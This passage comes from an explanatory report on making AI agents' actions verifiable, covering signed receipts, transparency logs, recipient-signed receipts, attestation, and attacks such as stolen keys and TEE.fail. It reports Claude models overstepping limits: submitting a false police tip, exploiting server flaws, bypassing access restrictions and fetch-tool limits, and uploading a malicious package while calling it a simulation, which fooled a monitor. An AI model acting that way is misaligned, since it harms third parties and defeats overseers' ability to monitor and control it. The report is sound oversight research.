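A vendor could also withhold an entire chain. Sahu recommends a separate chain for each signer, and Toraman's rules require an agent to start a new chain when it changes its signing key. An agent running on three servers might therefore produce three chains. If the shop received only two, it might find nothing wrong with either, so it needs to know how many to expect.

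### What an outside log adds

A vendor that holds the signing key could also delete receipt 23 later, then rebuild and re-sign the ones after it. Removing receipts from the end is easier because the vendor doesn't have to sign anything. If it drops the last two, the remaining 38 still pass every check. Farley considers this the most important omission to guard against, since the receipt an operator would most like to hide is usually recent.

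An outsider who already holds a checkpoint can detect both changes. *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) describes Brian Kuan's open-source recorder for AI agents, in which an outside witness periodically stores the number of records in the chain and the hash at its end. If the witness stored a count of 40 and the hash of the 40th receipt, neither the file of 38 receipts nor the rebuilt file of 39 will match.

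The shop could act as its own witness if the vendor sent it these two values every hour. The vendor could still change receipts between messages, so shorter intervals give better protection.

To create a trusted timestamp, an outside service signs the receipt's hash together with the current time, which shows that the receipt existed by then. A vendor that invents a receipt on Friday for a Monday refund can write "Monday" in the time field, but it can't get a Monday timestamp from an honest service. The timestamp doesn't show when the refund happened.

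SCITT combines signed statements with a shared log. The IETF published its architecture in June 2026, so SCITT is on firmer ground than the four drafts. Toraman describes how a vendor would register an action receipt:

1. The vendor puts the receipt in a signed envelope that identifies the vendor and the chain.
2. A transparency service, the operator of the log, confirms that the signing key belongs to that vendor. It also checks the receipt inside and its signature, and that the envelope names the right chain.
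3. The service adds the envelope to its log and returns a signed proof of registration.

SCITT also calls this proof a "receipt", so a vendor that offers "SCITT receipts" may mean the proofs of registration, the records of its agent's actions, or both.

Once the vendor has registered a receipt, it can't quietly replace that receipt, because the original stays in the log. Registration also makes it harder for the vendor to show one history to the shop and another to a regulator. To rule that out, outsiders must still compare versions of the log, and Toraman's draft does not require anyone to do so.

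An outside log would not contain the missing refund, because the vendor never had a receipt to submit. The witness would also have stored the number 40. Zhao's proof that a vendor's signed log cannot establish its own completeness still applies when an outsider holds the log's checkpoints.

### Stolen signing keys

All of these checks depend on the vendor keeping its signing key secret. Sahu warns that a thief with the key could sign receipts for events that never happened, or rewrite the chain from any point onwards. If the shop had stored hashes from before the theft, it could detect the rewriting, but not false receipts added to the end of the genuine chain.

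The theft of a vendor's key also casts doubt on honest receipts signed before it. Suppose the vendor discovers in December that someone stole its key in October, and the shop holds receipts dated August. If an outside log registered them in August, they are still good evidence of what the vendor signed. Otherwise the thief could have made them in November and backdated them, and Chueayen notes that the receipts alone can't show whether this happened. A vendor could also disown an embarrassing receipt by claiming that a thief made it.

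Farley recommends that issuers change their keys, which limits how many receipts one theft can affect. Keeping the key in attested hardware may make it harder to steal. But the shop's vendor holds the key legitimately, and as Seyedkazemi Ardebili points out, a legitimate holder can also sign a false record that no later signature check would reveal.

### Can an agent act undetected?

*Verifiability-First Agents* (Gupta, 2025) makes the much stronger claim that, with receipts, "an agent cannot perform an undetected operation". In this design, every tool call goes through a wrapper, which hashes the inputs, forwards the call, hashes the result and has a separate service sign the receipt. That service rejects any attempt to bypass this process. Other software checks the receipts for signs that the agent has departed from its instructions, and can have the agent paused.

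The claim holds only if the agent can't act except through the wrapper. For refunds, the vendor could arrange this by giving the payment processor's password only to the wrapper. Even then, a receipt may be incomplete. Gupta's test agents could run code, and a receipt for running a program doesn't necessarily list everything the program did.

The design is also meant to catch a misbehaving agent, but the shop has to consider a dishonest vendor. Vendor staff who control the wrapper and the password could issue a refund without creating a receipt.

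Gupta's results do not support such an absolute claim either. The receipts allowed a full reconstruction of the agent's actions in 85% of 150 test episodes, compared with 73% for ordinary log monitoring. The paper's figures are also inconsistent. The text gives a false-alarm rate below 7%, while the results table gives 9%. The text reports a 12.4% reduction in detection time compared with log monitoring, but the times in the table imply about 45%.

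Recording software can also miss actions by accident, as Seyedkazemi Ardebili found when testing NovaFabric, a system that captures an agent's activity and seals it in a signed record. One early version recorded no model calls because it was monitoring the wrong connection. Another version lost all network calls, file changes and human approvals without producing an error message. The tests detected this loss by comparing each record with a list of the kinds of evidence it should contain.

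After repairs, NovaFabric recorded all 130 expected model calls and all 430 expected calls to tools connected through MCP, a common standard for linking agents to tools. On average, though, its records contained only 65% of the kinds of evidence on the lists. That figure measures kinds of evidence, not events, and most of the shortfall came from activity that NovaFabric could not yet capture, such as commands run directly on the computer.

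### Costs and trials so far

The few available measurements suggest that receipts need not slow an agent much. Gupta reports an average slowdown of less than 6.5%. Seyedkazemi Ardebili compared 100 pairs of runs with and without NovaFabric and found an average slowdown of 3.2%, but the 95% interval ran from 10.5% faster to 16.9% slower, so the test could not separate the effect of recording from normal variation between runs. The record of one run averaged about 76 kilobytes, so storage needs would be small.

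There is less evidence that the drafts work in practice:

- **Toraman:** Nobody has published a reproducible trial of registering these receipts with an outside SCITT service. The draft's reference software does not yet produce the envelopes that such a service would accept.
- **Farley:** The draft lists eleven implementations, but eight come from Farley's own projects. The other three are a Microsoft toolkit that reads receipts, an Amazon policy engine and Sigstore's log, and none of them signs receipts.
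- **Sahu:** Commercial software for Macs already uses the format, and four programs can check its receipts.

Sahu, Farley and Chueayen give no measurements of how much their receipts slow an agent, or of how many actions go unrecorded.

Kuan told Zorz that vendors adopt records like these because it "closes deals", though most early users of Halo-record were engineers and security researchers trying it out. He also expects pressure from standards such as AIUC-1. He says these now require tamper-evident logging, but that control is only supplemental in AIUC-1's July 2026 release.

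## Records held by those the agent acted on

Receipts signed by a vendor can't reveal an action that its software failed to record, so the recipient's own records are the obvious place to look. On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The police had the message and Anthropic had the transcript of the run that produced it, but nobody knew to look for the evidence. The police learned that an AI had sent the tip only when Anthropic told them in October.

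### The false tip

Anthropic had asked Claude to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One of the pages was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the police collect tips about open homicide cases. Claude filled in the form and indicated that it might have information about one of the murders.

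CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic notified the police on 7 October. The police then found the submission in the website's tip records and confirmed that it had been marked as spam and never forwarded to them. They said that technology companies must keep their systems from sending false information to law enforcement. According to The Business Times (2026), they called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". The 81-day delay includes both the time Anthropic took to notice the tip and any time between noticing it and telling the police.

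Two days later the company published Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It describes four kinds of behaviour:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to avoid the limits of Claude's own tool for fetching web pages

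Anthropic attributed most of the behaviour to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around an obstacle when it should stop. It said it was changing its training in response. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company also cut off live web access for internal evaluations.

According to Anthropic, the cases it had identified so far had minimal real-world impact. It notified every government agency involved but didn't name the organisations publicly, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those reasons are fair, but outsiders have only Anthropic's word about the unnamed cases. In Philadelphia, the police could confirm from their own records that the tip had arrived and that nobody had forwarded it to them.

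### Searching millions of transcripts

A company can hold a transcript without knowing what it contains. A month before the October report, Anthropic had described its search for a more serious kind of incident, in which Claude broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. It then discovered that it had missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access. One of those transcripts contained a fourth incident, which had happened in January.

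Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others as severe. This larger search included many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, but the Philadelphia run may not have been among them. Even if it was, a search for severe break-ins could reasonably have passed over a false tip.

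A model's written reasoning can also mislead readers of the transcript. In one of the four incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, while repeatedly describing its surroundings as a simulation. Anthropic later tested new monitoring software that checks a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. The software would have missed this incident because it classified the harm as not real based on that reasoning. PyPI's record of an upload doesn't depend on the model's reasoning.

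The recipient's record has the opposite weakness, because it shows an action but not what led to it. The police had a message that looked like spam, and a public tip site may receive many of those. If Claude's request had carried a signature identifying it as an AI agent's, the website could have recorded that with the tip. But Staufer and colleagues found in their survey that few agents sign their requests.

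### How a recipient would sign a receipt

In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera proposes Sello, a protocol that would turn recipients' records into signed evidence for the agent's owner. For the refund agent, the owner is the online shop and the recipient is the payment processor.

The shop begins by creating a pair of encryption keys. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message, but only the shop's secret key can decrypt it. The public key goes into the agent's authorisation token, the digital pass that the agent shows to each service it uses. The token's issuer signs it, so the vendor can't replace the shop's key with its own without invalidating the token. When the agent requests a refund, the following happens:

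1. The processor checks the signature on the token.
2. It issues the refund or refuses it.
3. It writes a receipt with the type of action, the result, the time, and hashes of the request and the response.
4. It encrypts the receipt with the shop's public key.
5. It signs the encrypted receipt with its own secret key.
6. It sends the receipt to a transparency log named in the token, and the log returns a proof that it has included the receipt.

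Each receipt also includes an unencrypted hash of the token. To find its receipts, the shop computes the same hash and searches the log for it. For each receipt, it then checks the log's proof, looks up the processor's public key, verifies the signature and decrypts the contents.

If the processor had signed receipts for all 41 refunds, the shop would find 41 in the log and could compare them with the vendor's 40. It still might not learn who received the extra refund, because the receipt's required fields contain only a hash of the request. The shop could get the customer and amount from the processor's ordinary records, or from the receipt's optional fields if the processor had included them there.

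Many shops can already download a list of refunds from their payment processor, and that list would reveal the gap without any new protocol. Signed receipts would be more useful when the shop has to convince someone else, such as a court or a regulator, that it hasn't edited the list. They would also help with services where the vendor, rather than the shop, holds the account.

### What the protocol protects

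Figuera's security argument assumes an attacker who controls the agent, its runtime and its network connection, so it covers a dishonest vendor. It is an informal argument rather than a mathematical proof, and each of its main claims depends on a further condition.

| Claim | Reason | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor can't forge a receipt | It doesn't have the processor's signing key | The processor keeps that key secret |
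| Nobody can alter a receipt unnoticed | Any change makes the signature fail | The shop has the processor's correct public key |
| People who read the log can't read the receipts | Decryption requires the shop's secret key | The token contains the shop's real public key |
| The log's operator can't quietly change or remove a receipt | Independent witnesses also sign the log's root hash | The witnesses are honest, and the shop checks their signatures |

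Despite the encryption, anyone reading the log can see which service signed each receipt and which receipts share a token. Anyone who holds a token can search the log for it, and the agent shows its token to every service it calls. If the shop's agent uses one token everywhere, the payment processor could find out which other participating services the agent uses.

Sello also limits the damage from a stolen signing key, because the shop judges each receipt by when the log added it. If a thief takes the processor's key on 1 October and the processor cancels it from 10 October, the shop rejects anything added from 10 October onwards and still accepts September's receipts. False receipts the thief submitted between the two dates would pass.

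### Tests on one laptop

Figuera measured how long the cryptography takes on an Apple laptop, using a simulated log on the same machine. In the largest tests, creating a receipt took a median of about 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took about 0.28. An owner could check 100,000 receipts in about 32 seconds at the measured batch speed. A complete signed receipt is 467 bytes, regardless of the size of the request.

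These figures suggest that the cryptography wouldn't slow a payment processor much. They don't include the time to send receipts to a real log, although a service could do that in the background after answering the agent. The tests also involved no outside services, so they don't show how many actions the receipts would cover in practice.

The paper compares Sello with seven other systems and finds that only Sello has all four properties Figuera considers necessary. Since Figuera chose the properties, this is weak evidence that Sello is better. The comparison also doesn't credit Signet with recipient signing, even though in Signet the server that receives a tool call signs its response with its own key. One possible justification is that a vendor may run the server itself, and then the signature wouldn't be independent.

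### Services have to take part

Figuera puts adoption at zero in 2026 and concedes that services currently have no reason to issue these receipts. Figuera suggests this could change if regulators required receipts, payment systems refused to settle transactions without them, or customers paid more for services that provide them. Payments look like the most promising place to start, because processors already keep careful records and have a direct relationship with the merchant. It is harder to see why the operator of a small website would sign receipts for strangers' agents.

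The shop also needs a reliable way to find each service's public key. Sello uses a registry file signed by a central operator, which Figuera describes as a stopgap. Whoever controls that registry could list a false key for the payment processor and then sign receipts in the processor's name.

Identifying the agent is harder still. Sello's receipts are linked to a token, and the shop can search only for tokens it knows about. If the vendor issued the 41st refund using a different token, or its own password for the payment account, the shop's search wouldn't find it. The processor's full list of refunds from the shop's account would include that refund however the vendor had logged in. The shop should therefore keep checking that list even if the processor adopts Sello.

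In Philadelphia, Sello would have worked only if Claude had presented a token and the police website had been set up to read it. The token would have immediately identified the visitor as an agent. The receipt would have gone to the agent's owner, presumably Anthropic, which already had the transcript. It could still have helped Anthropic find the tip, because a list of receipts from outside services is much shorter than 481 million transcripts.

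### Actions that leave no receipt

Some actions have no outside recipient. No other company would see the refund agent copy the shop's customer list to another folder on the vendor's servers, or see the vendor's staff read the list or use it to train a model. An agent can also choose services that don't sign receipts. In either case the shop would find nothing in the log, just as if the agent had been idle.

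Figuera outlines a partial remedy in which selected services send the owner a regular signal whether or not the agent has called them. If the signals stopped, the owner would know that someone was blocking messages. Nobody has built this, and it wouldn't reveal the agent's actions at other services.

A recipient can also lie. A payment processor colluding with the vendor could sign a receipt for a refund that never happened, or withhold the receipt for one that did. An action that involves several independent services is harder to fake, since all of them would have to cooperate. For example, a genuine refund should also appear on the customer's bank statement. Figuera's protocol needs at least one honest service, and that service can confirm only what it observed.

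Even honest receipts may fail to reach the shop. A log's proof shows that a particular receipt is in the log, but not that the operator has returned every receipt that matches a search. If the log held 41 receipts and the operator returned 40, all 40 would pass every check. Figuera suggests three ways to deal with this:

- The log could sign a statement that its answer is complete, which would at least make the operator accountable for an omission.
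- The shop could download the whole log and search it on its own computer. This is expensive but doesn't rely on the operator's search results.
- Services could send each receipt to several independent logs, so that hiding one would require all the logs to cooperate.

The first version of Sello includes none of these. Sigstore's log, which Sello uses as its reference, may not support searches by token without extra software. Figuera advises anyone who needs a complete record for an audit to add one of the three.

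### Asking outside institutions before the agent acts

A receipt arrives after the money has gone. Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, proposes collecting independent evidence beforehand, in the way that a pharmacist checks a prescription before handing over a controlled drug. The agent can plan however it likes, but it can't carry out certain high-risk actions itself. It has to apply to a separate program, called a hub, which works as follows:

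1. The agent declares the action it wants to take. The hub replies with a random identifier for that request and a list of the facts it needs.
2. The agent asks an independent source to confirm each fact. Each source signs its answer together with the identifier and an expiry time.
3. The agent sends the answers to the hub, which checks the signatures, identifiers and expiry times and makes sure that nothing is missing.
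4. The hub applies a fixed rule to the facts. If the rule permits the action, the hub carries it out or gives the agent a narrow permission to do so. Otherwise it refuses.
5. The hub records the decision and the evidence in a tamper-evident log.

Because every answer contains the identifier, the agent can't reuse earlier evidence for a new request. In one of the paper's examples, before an agent can release new software, the hub requires signed evidence that the software passed its tests, that at least two reviewers approved it, and that a security scan found no serious flaws. In another, before an agent can prescribe a controlled drug, separate sources have to confirm the patient's details, the absence of dangerous drug interactions, and a valid licence to prescribe.

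The shop could check with a delivery company that the returned parcel had arrived, and check its own system for the price and any earlier refund of the order. These records would be better evidence of a proper refund than a vendor's note that its policy check had passed, because the vendor would control neither source.

It works only if the agent and the vendor have no other way to issue refunds. If the vendor ran the hub or kept the password to the payment account, its staff could pay out money without asking anyone. The shop could prevent this by running the hub itself and keeping the password there.

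Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges several other limits. A source can sign a false statement, and a true one can become outdated before the agent acts, though a short expiry time reduces that risk. An agent could also break a harmful plan into steps that are each permitted. Gathering evidence takes time, so the method may be too slow for routine actions. A shop might use it for a £2,000 refund but not for a £5 one. The paper supports the idea with a proof-of-concept program and worked examples, not a trial in a working business.

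### When more checking leads to more hiding

All these checks assume that a vendor won't change its behaviour to avoid them. In October 2026 the economists Gans and Holden published a theoretical model in which more auditing can deter some violations and encourage vendors to conceal others. The model does not measure how often either effect occurs among real vendors.

Invented figures show one way this could happen. Suppose a vendor can gain £25 from a small violation or £100 from a large one. It pays a £400 fine if an auditor catches it, and it can hide a violation completely for £30. If auditors check 5% of cases, the expected fine is £20, so the vendor commits both violations without hiding them. If they check 20%, the expected fine rises to £80. The vendor then gives up the small violation, which would lose money whether hidden or not, but it still commits the large one, spending £30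 to hide it from the auditors and keeping the other £70.

Recipients' records can make violations more expensive to hide. If the payment processor keeps its own list of refunds, the vendor can't conceal one just by deleting a line from its log. If hiding the large violation now cost £150, the vendor would no longer gain by hiding it. It might still commit the violation openly, because the £100 gain exceeds the expected fine of £80, but the auditors would have a chance of catching it. The vendor could also switch to violations that no outsider records, such as misusing the shop's customer data on its own servers.

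## Tying an agent's record to attested hardware

No outsider records what happens inside the vendor's servers, but remote attestation lets a server's hardware report which software the server loaded. Signed provenance can't show this. In 2026 the researcher Anton Sokolov proposed joining the hardware's report to the agent's signed record of each action, so that an outsider could check both together.

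### How remote attestation works

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, IETF RFC 9334, January 2023) defines seven roles. The table leaves out the two that belong to the administrators who set the rules that the Verifier and the Relying Party apply.

| Role in RFC 9334 | Task | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about its own software | The vendor's server |
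| Endorser | Vouches for the hardware that measures and signs | The chip's manufacturer |
| Reference Value Provider | Supplies the known good measurements | Whoever publishes the hashes of version 2.4 |
| Verifier | Checks the evidence and issues a result | A checking service |
| Relying Party | Decides what to do with the result | The shop |

RFC 9334 uses "Verifier" only for the party that checks the hardware's evidence. Calling that party the "checking service" avoids confusion with the customers, auditors and regulators who verify an agent's conduct more broadly.

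One common source of this evidence is a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that holds keys and stores measurements. A measurement is usually a hash of a piece of software. Software can't write a value of its choice into the TPM's measurement registers. It can only add a measurement, and the chip then computes:

new value = hash(old value followed by measurement)

The register's final value depends on every measurement and their order. If the vendor loaded version 2.3 instead of 2.4, the register would hold a different value, and no later measurement could feasibly produce the expected one.

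A check of the refund agent's server would go like this:

1. When the server starts, a small program in read-only memory measures the next program before running it. That program measures the one after it, and so on up to the operating system and, if the vendor has arranged it, the agent.
2. The checking service sends the server a nonce, an unpredictable number that it uses only once.
3. The TPM signs a hash of the register values, together with the nonce, using its attestation key. The signed report is the quote.
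4. The checking service verifies the signature and uses the manufacturer's endorsement to confirm that the key belongs to a genuine chip.
5. It confirms that the quote contains the nonce it sent, and compares the measurements with the reference values.
6. It signs a result, and the shop decides whether to keep trusting the server.

The TPM stores the measurements that other components give it and doesn't inspect the software. The first component must be hard for the vendor to change, because an altered one could pass on false measurements of everything after it. A trusted execution environment can also produce quotes, and it isolates the running software from the machine's operator.

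RFC 9334 allows one company to fill several roles. If the vendor also ran the checking service, the shop would again have to take the vendor's word. The shop can avoid this by collecting the quote from the vendor and forwarding it to a service of its own choice, which the RFC calls the "background-check model". In the "passport model", the vendor gets the result from the checking service and presents it to customers. The shop then has to check that the result is recent and comes from a service it trusts.

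### Why the check needs a nonce

Suppose the vendor ran the approved software on Monday and replaced it on Tuesday. Monday's quote would still have a valid signature and the right measurements, so the vendor could present it as new. Including a nonce from the checking service's challenge in the quote prevents this, because it shows that the hardware signed the quote after the service issued the challenge.

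Birkholz and colleagues describe two other ways to show that a quote is fresh. The quote can include a timestamp, but many trusted execution environments lack a trustworthy clock of their own. Alternatively, a separate service can send out a new identifier at regular intervals, and the checking service accepts only quotes that contain a recent one.

A nonce shows when the hardware signed the quote, not when it took the measurements. An IETF draft (2026) gives the example of a program that runs early in start-up, whose measurement normally changes only when someone updates the program. The server's state may also change immediately after the hardware signs. A quote from 14:00 is therefore weak evidence about the software that issued a refund at 14:32, unless something connects the two.

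### Joining the quote to the action record

Sokolov's proposal makes that connection using an "action evidence package". This is a signed record, much like an action receipt, of what the agent did, who authorised it and what the outcome was.

A quote has a field for data supplied by the requester, and the TPM signs this field too. Sokolov fills it with a value computed from the nonce and the hash of the action's outcome. For refund 17, the quote would cover both the server's software and an outcome such as "£45 refunded". If the vendor later changed the record to £25, the new outcome would not match the quote.

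The reviewer gets two verdicts. The first concerns authority, which can be authorised, unauthorised or indeterminate, and comes from the action record and the applicable policy. The second concerns the machine:

- **Attested:** the measurements match the reference values.
- **Contested:** the quote is genuine, but the measurements don't match.
- **Expired:** the quote is too old, or a key or other material it depends on has lapsed.

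Sokolov considers the combination of "authorised" and "contested" the most interesting. In that case, the refund looks proper in the vendor's record, but the hardware attestation does not match the software the vendor claims was running.

Sokolov first tried this with a simulated TPM and a simple checker written for the purpose. The expected software with a new nonce came out as attested, a changed model measurement as contested, and an old quote offered in response to a new nonce as expired. The checker rejected a genuine quote paired with a false outcome.

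These results show that the parts can work together, but they are not evidence about real hardware. The action record was synthetic, and an arbitrary hash was used in place of a model's measurement. The action was authorised in every case, so the trial covered only three of the nine possible pairs of verdicts.

Sokolov acknowledges that putting application data into a quote is not new. Intel's SGX, an older trusted execution environment, has a field for such data, and the open-source system Keylime already checks TPM quotes continuously. Sokolov's contribution is to apply the method to records of an agent's actions.

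The joined record also doesn't let an outsider reproduce the agent's decision, because the same model can answer the same request differently. Sokolov notes that repeating the decision exactly would require recording the settings that control the model's random choices and the state of the random number generator. Even then, the calculations would have to run on a fixed set-up, because parallel processors can round the same sum differently.

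### A more cautious version

Sokolov (2026) set out the proposal in an Internet-Draft, *Composing Application-Layer Action Evidence with Remote Attestation Procedures*. The draft is an individual submission, and in it Sokolov asks the relevant IETF working group whether a new document is needed. In the sixth revision, dated 31 August, Sokolov states that joining a record to an attestation quote does not turn a self-reported action into "an independently observed fact".

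The draft works through a payment. A person approves a mandate for an agent to pay one named supplier, up to a fixed amount and before a certain date. When the agent submits the payment, the recording software stores hashes of the mandate, the payment instruction and the payment service's response, along with a reference to the hardware's evidence. The checking service then judges the state of the machine. The party relying on the result has to check separately that:

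- the mandate is valid and covers this supplier and amount
- the hashes match the instruction and response that it saw for itself
- nobody has used the same action identifier before
- the checking service's result still applies.

The second check requires a record from outside the vendor, which for the shop is the payment processor's list. Attestation therefore supplements the recipient's records but does not replace them.

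The revision also covers the case where a vendor adds the hash of each action record to a TPM register instead of using the free field alone. After refund 17, that register would hold a value that nobody could have published in advance as a known-good reference value. The draft therefore gives the checking service the approved value from before the record was added. The service repeats the chip's calculation with the hash of refund 17's record to get the expected value, then compares that with the quote.

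### The missing nonce check in Veraison

Veraison is an open-source checking service that began at the chip designer Arm and now belongs to a Linux Foundation project. In *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes*, Sokolov (2026) tested whether this established software would reach the same verdicts as the simple checker. The test ran on a single workstation on 27 and 28 June, again with an imitation TPM. This time the hash of the outcome went into a register, and the free field held only the nonce.

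Veraison accepted the genuine quote. It rejected a quote with a different outcome because the register no longer matched the reference value, and a quote with one altered byte because the signature was no longer valid. Sokolov confirmed the first result with a separate program.

There was no equivalent of the "expired" verdict, however. Veraison uses a separate module, or scheme, for each type of hardware evidence. The scheme Sokolov used, tpm-enacttrust, checked the signature and the measurements but never compared the nonce in the quote with the one Veraison issued, so an old but genuine quote could pass. Veraison also repeated its own nonce in the final result, which could mislead a reader into thinking it had compared the two.

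Sokolov then read the code of four other schemes:

| Scheme | Kind of evidence | Compares the nonce? | How Sokolov established this |
|---|---|---|---|
| tpm-enacttrust | TPM | No | Read the code and ran the scheme |
| parsec-tpm | TPM | No | Read the code |
| psa-iot | Other hardware platform | Yes | Read the code |
| arm-cca | Other hardware platform | Yes | Read the code |
| sevsnp | Other hardware platform | Yes | Read the code |

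The finding about the original tpm-enacttrust scheme also rests on its code, because the run with unmodified software did not include an old quote, according to the August draft. The code is good evidence, since it lacks the comparison needed to reject an old quote. Sokolov did test a repaired version, which passed a quote in the session that had requested it and failed the identical quote in a later session.

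The repair makes the nonce from the quote available to Veraison's rules and adds a rule that compares it with the expected nonce. Sokolov reported the problem to the project on 28 June, before publishing the paper. On 10 July a Veraison contributor proposed a change that makes the nonce available to the rules and adds tests for old quotes, and a maintainer approved it. The paper doesn't record whether the project merged the change. The proposal left out the comparison rule, so anyone who uses this scheme should confirm that their own rules compare the nonces.

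The flaw was in a reference scheme, which developers use as a model for their own systems, and Sokolov identified no production service that it affected. A real TPM would not have helped, because the omission was in the software that checks the quote. A signed pass from a checking service therefore doesn't prove to the shop that the service made every necessary check. The shop could ask the service to show that it rejects an old quote.

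The experiment provides less support for the proposal itself. The paper describes the test as end-to-end, but the August draft calls it a "platform-side feasibility exercise" and says it was not an end-to-end implementation. Veraison never received the action record or checked whether anyone had authorised the action. Sokolov had also given it the exact register value to expect for that one synthetic record. A trial with a physical TPM was planned for July, but the August draft reports only results from an imitation one.

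### Reference values and Apple's Private Cloud Compute

A quote contains hashes, which the shop can use only if someone it trusts has identified the software they correspond to. Another IETF (2026) draft defines a standard format for reference values, the expected hashes that a quote is checked against. These could come from manufacturers, distributors or device owners. If the refund agent's vendor supplied only the hash of version 2.4, a matching quote would show that the server had loaded what the vendor calls version 2.4. The shop still wouldn't know what that software does unless someone independent could examine it.

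Apple has built a large working system on this principle. Private Cloud Compute, which it introduced in 2024, handles AI requests from iPhones and other Apple devices that are too demanding for the device itself. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes how a device decides which servers to trust:

1. Apple publishes the measurements of all the software that runs on the servers in an append-only transparency log.
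2. Each server attests to the software it has loaded.
3. The device compares the server's measurements with the log.
4. It encrypts the user's request so that only servers with matching measurements can read it.

The user doesn't have to examine anything, because a server running unlisted software never gets a key to the request. Apple also commits to publishing the software images within 90 days of a release entering the log, so that researchers can inspect them and confirm that they match the log entry. Devices can therefore rely on software before outsiders have seen it. Most of what Apple publishes is compiled programs, with source code for only some of the security-critical parts.

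Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, from June 2026, announced that some requests would run outside Apple's own data centres, on Google Cloud machines with Intel processors, NVIDIA graphics chips and Google's Titan security chip. Attestation on these machines relies on at least two independent manufacturers for components that could leak user data if compromised. Apple still decides which software its devices will trust. It promised to publish the software for these machines and, later in the year, an updated security guide. It planned to phase in the full set of protections during a summer preview, so anyone assessing the machines should check which are active now.

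Even this system relies partly on auditors. Before a server goes into use, Apple inspects its components and issues a certificate for its keys, and devices refuse to send data to a server without a valid certificate. A user can't check that process from a quote. Apple commissioned Ernst & Young to examine its controls over the system that prepares the servers. Apple's *Management’s Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2026), a SOC 3 report (the public counterpart of SOC 2), gives the results. It covers May 2025 to April 2026, a period that ended before the Google announcement.

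Published and attested software can also contain serious flaws. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (Sentry, 2026) reported that Apple had paid Drinor Selmanaj, founder of the security company Sentry, $150,000 for finding one in Private Cloud Compute. According to *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability* (Amir, 2026), the flaw allowed files to be written with the highest level of access and telemetry, the operating data that servers send out, to be redirected. A server running the flawed release would have passed attestation because its software matched what Apple had published.

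Private Cloud Compute is only a partial model for the refund agent, since Apple designed it to protect privacy. It deletes a user's data after answering the request and has no general-purpose logging, whereas the shop needs the vendor's software to record every refund. The vendor could still copy Apple's method by publishing software that keeps these records and letting the shop's systems check that the servers are running it. A vendor that didn't want to publish its software might instead let an independent auditor examine it and sign the reference values.

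### What a valid quote leaves open

A TPM signs whatever hash it receives. If the vendor's software records a £25 refund when the agent paid out £45, the chip will sign the hash of the false record. Sokolov argues in the August draft that a hardware TPM may protect the key better, but the truth of the record depends on the software that wrote it. Attestation supports the record's accuracy only if the measured programs include the recording software and someone trustworthy has examined that software.

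Accurate recording software doesn't ensure that the agent makes good decisions. Version 2.4 might misread the returns policy or obey a fraudulent instruction in a customer's email, and the quote would not change. Otsuka and colleagues observe that credentials for a running program authenticate "the container and not the content", and prove nothing about what the program will do next.

The quote covers only what the vendor measures, so it may also omit the model's weights and the agent's instructions. If the vendor rents the model from another company, that company's servers would need their own attestation.

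Attested software can also process false information correctly. In September 2026 Apple announced Reference Image, a camera mode that signs image data at the sensor and uses Private Cloud Compute to turn it into a finished photograph. Apple says experts can examine the software to confirm that it doesn't alter the picture (quoted in Tsai, *Apple Reference Image*, 2026). But developers pointed out that someone could photograph a screen with the camera (InfoQ, *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor*, 2026). The signature would be genuine even if the scene on the screen was fake. Similarly, the refund agent could run correctly and still pay a customer because of a false delivery notice.

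Finally, a quote describes only one machine. The vendor could attest the server that issued 40 refunds while another server, or an employee with the payment password, issued the 41st. The shop could make this harder by releasing the payment credential only to servers that pass attestation, as RFC 9334 describes for confidential data. If the attested software kept the credential secret and recorded every use, an unrecorded refund would require a flaw in that software or a way around the hardware's protection.

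The shop would then rely heavily on the hardware manufacturer. The protection also fails if someone extracts an attestation key, because they can then sign quotes for software the server never loaded. Researchers have extracted such keys from some trusted execution environments.

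## Forged hardware reports in the TEE.fail research

Remote attestation works only if the server's owner can't get at the signing key. In October 2025, a team mostly from Georgia Tech and Purdue University demonstrated an attack, named TEE.fail, that lets an owner do so. With physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment, they took attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines and signed false quotes that passed verification.

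### What the researchers forged

A trusted execution environment (TEE) encrypts data before it reaches the server's memory chips. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) traces the attack to one property of this encryption on current server processors. The same data at the same address always gives the same encrypted output, so anyone who can watch the memory traffic can recognise repeated values. Intel's earlier TEE for personal computers did not have this weakness. Intel accepted it on servers to protect far more memory, up to 1 terabyte instead of 512 megabytes.

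Earlier work put the cost of equipment for watching memory traffic at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 survey by a staff member of the blockchain company Ritual, puts the attack time at about 15 minutes.

Intel's two TEEs for servers are SGX, which protects part of a program, and the newer TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine. Attestation for both depends on a key that Intel certifies for each machine. Once the researchers had that key, they could sign an attestation report, called a quote, with any contents. According to the Ritual survey, one of their quotes listed nonsense in place of the software's measurements and still passed at Intel's highest trust level, "UpToDate".

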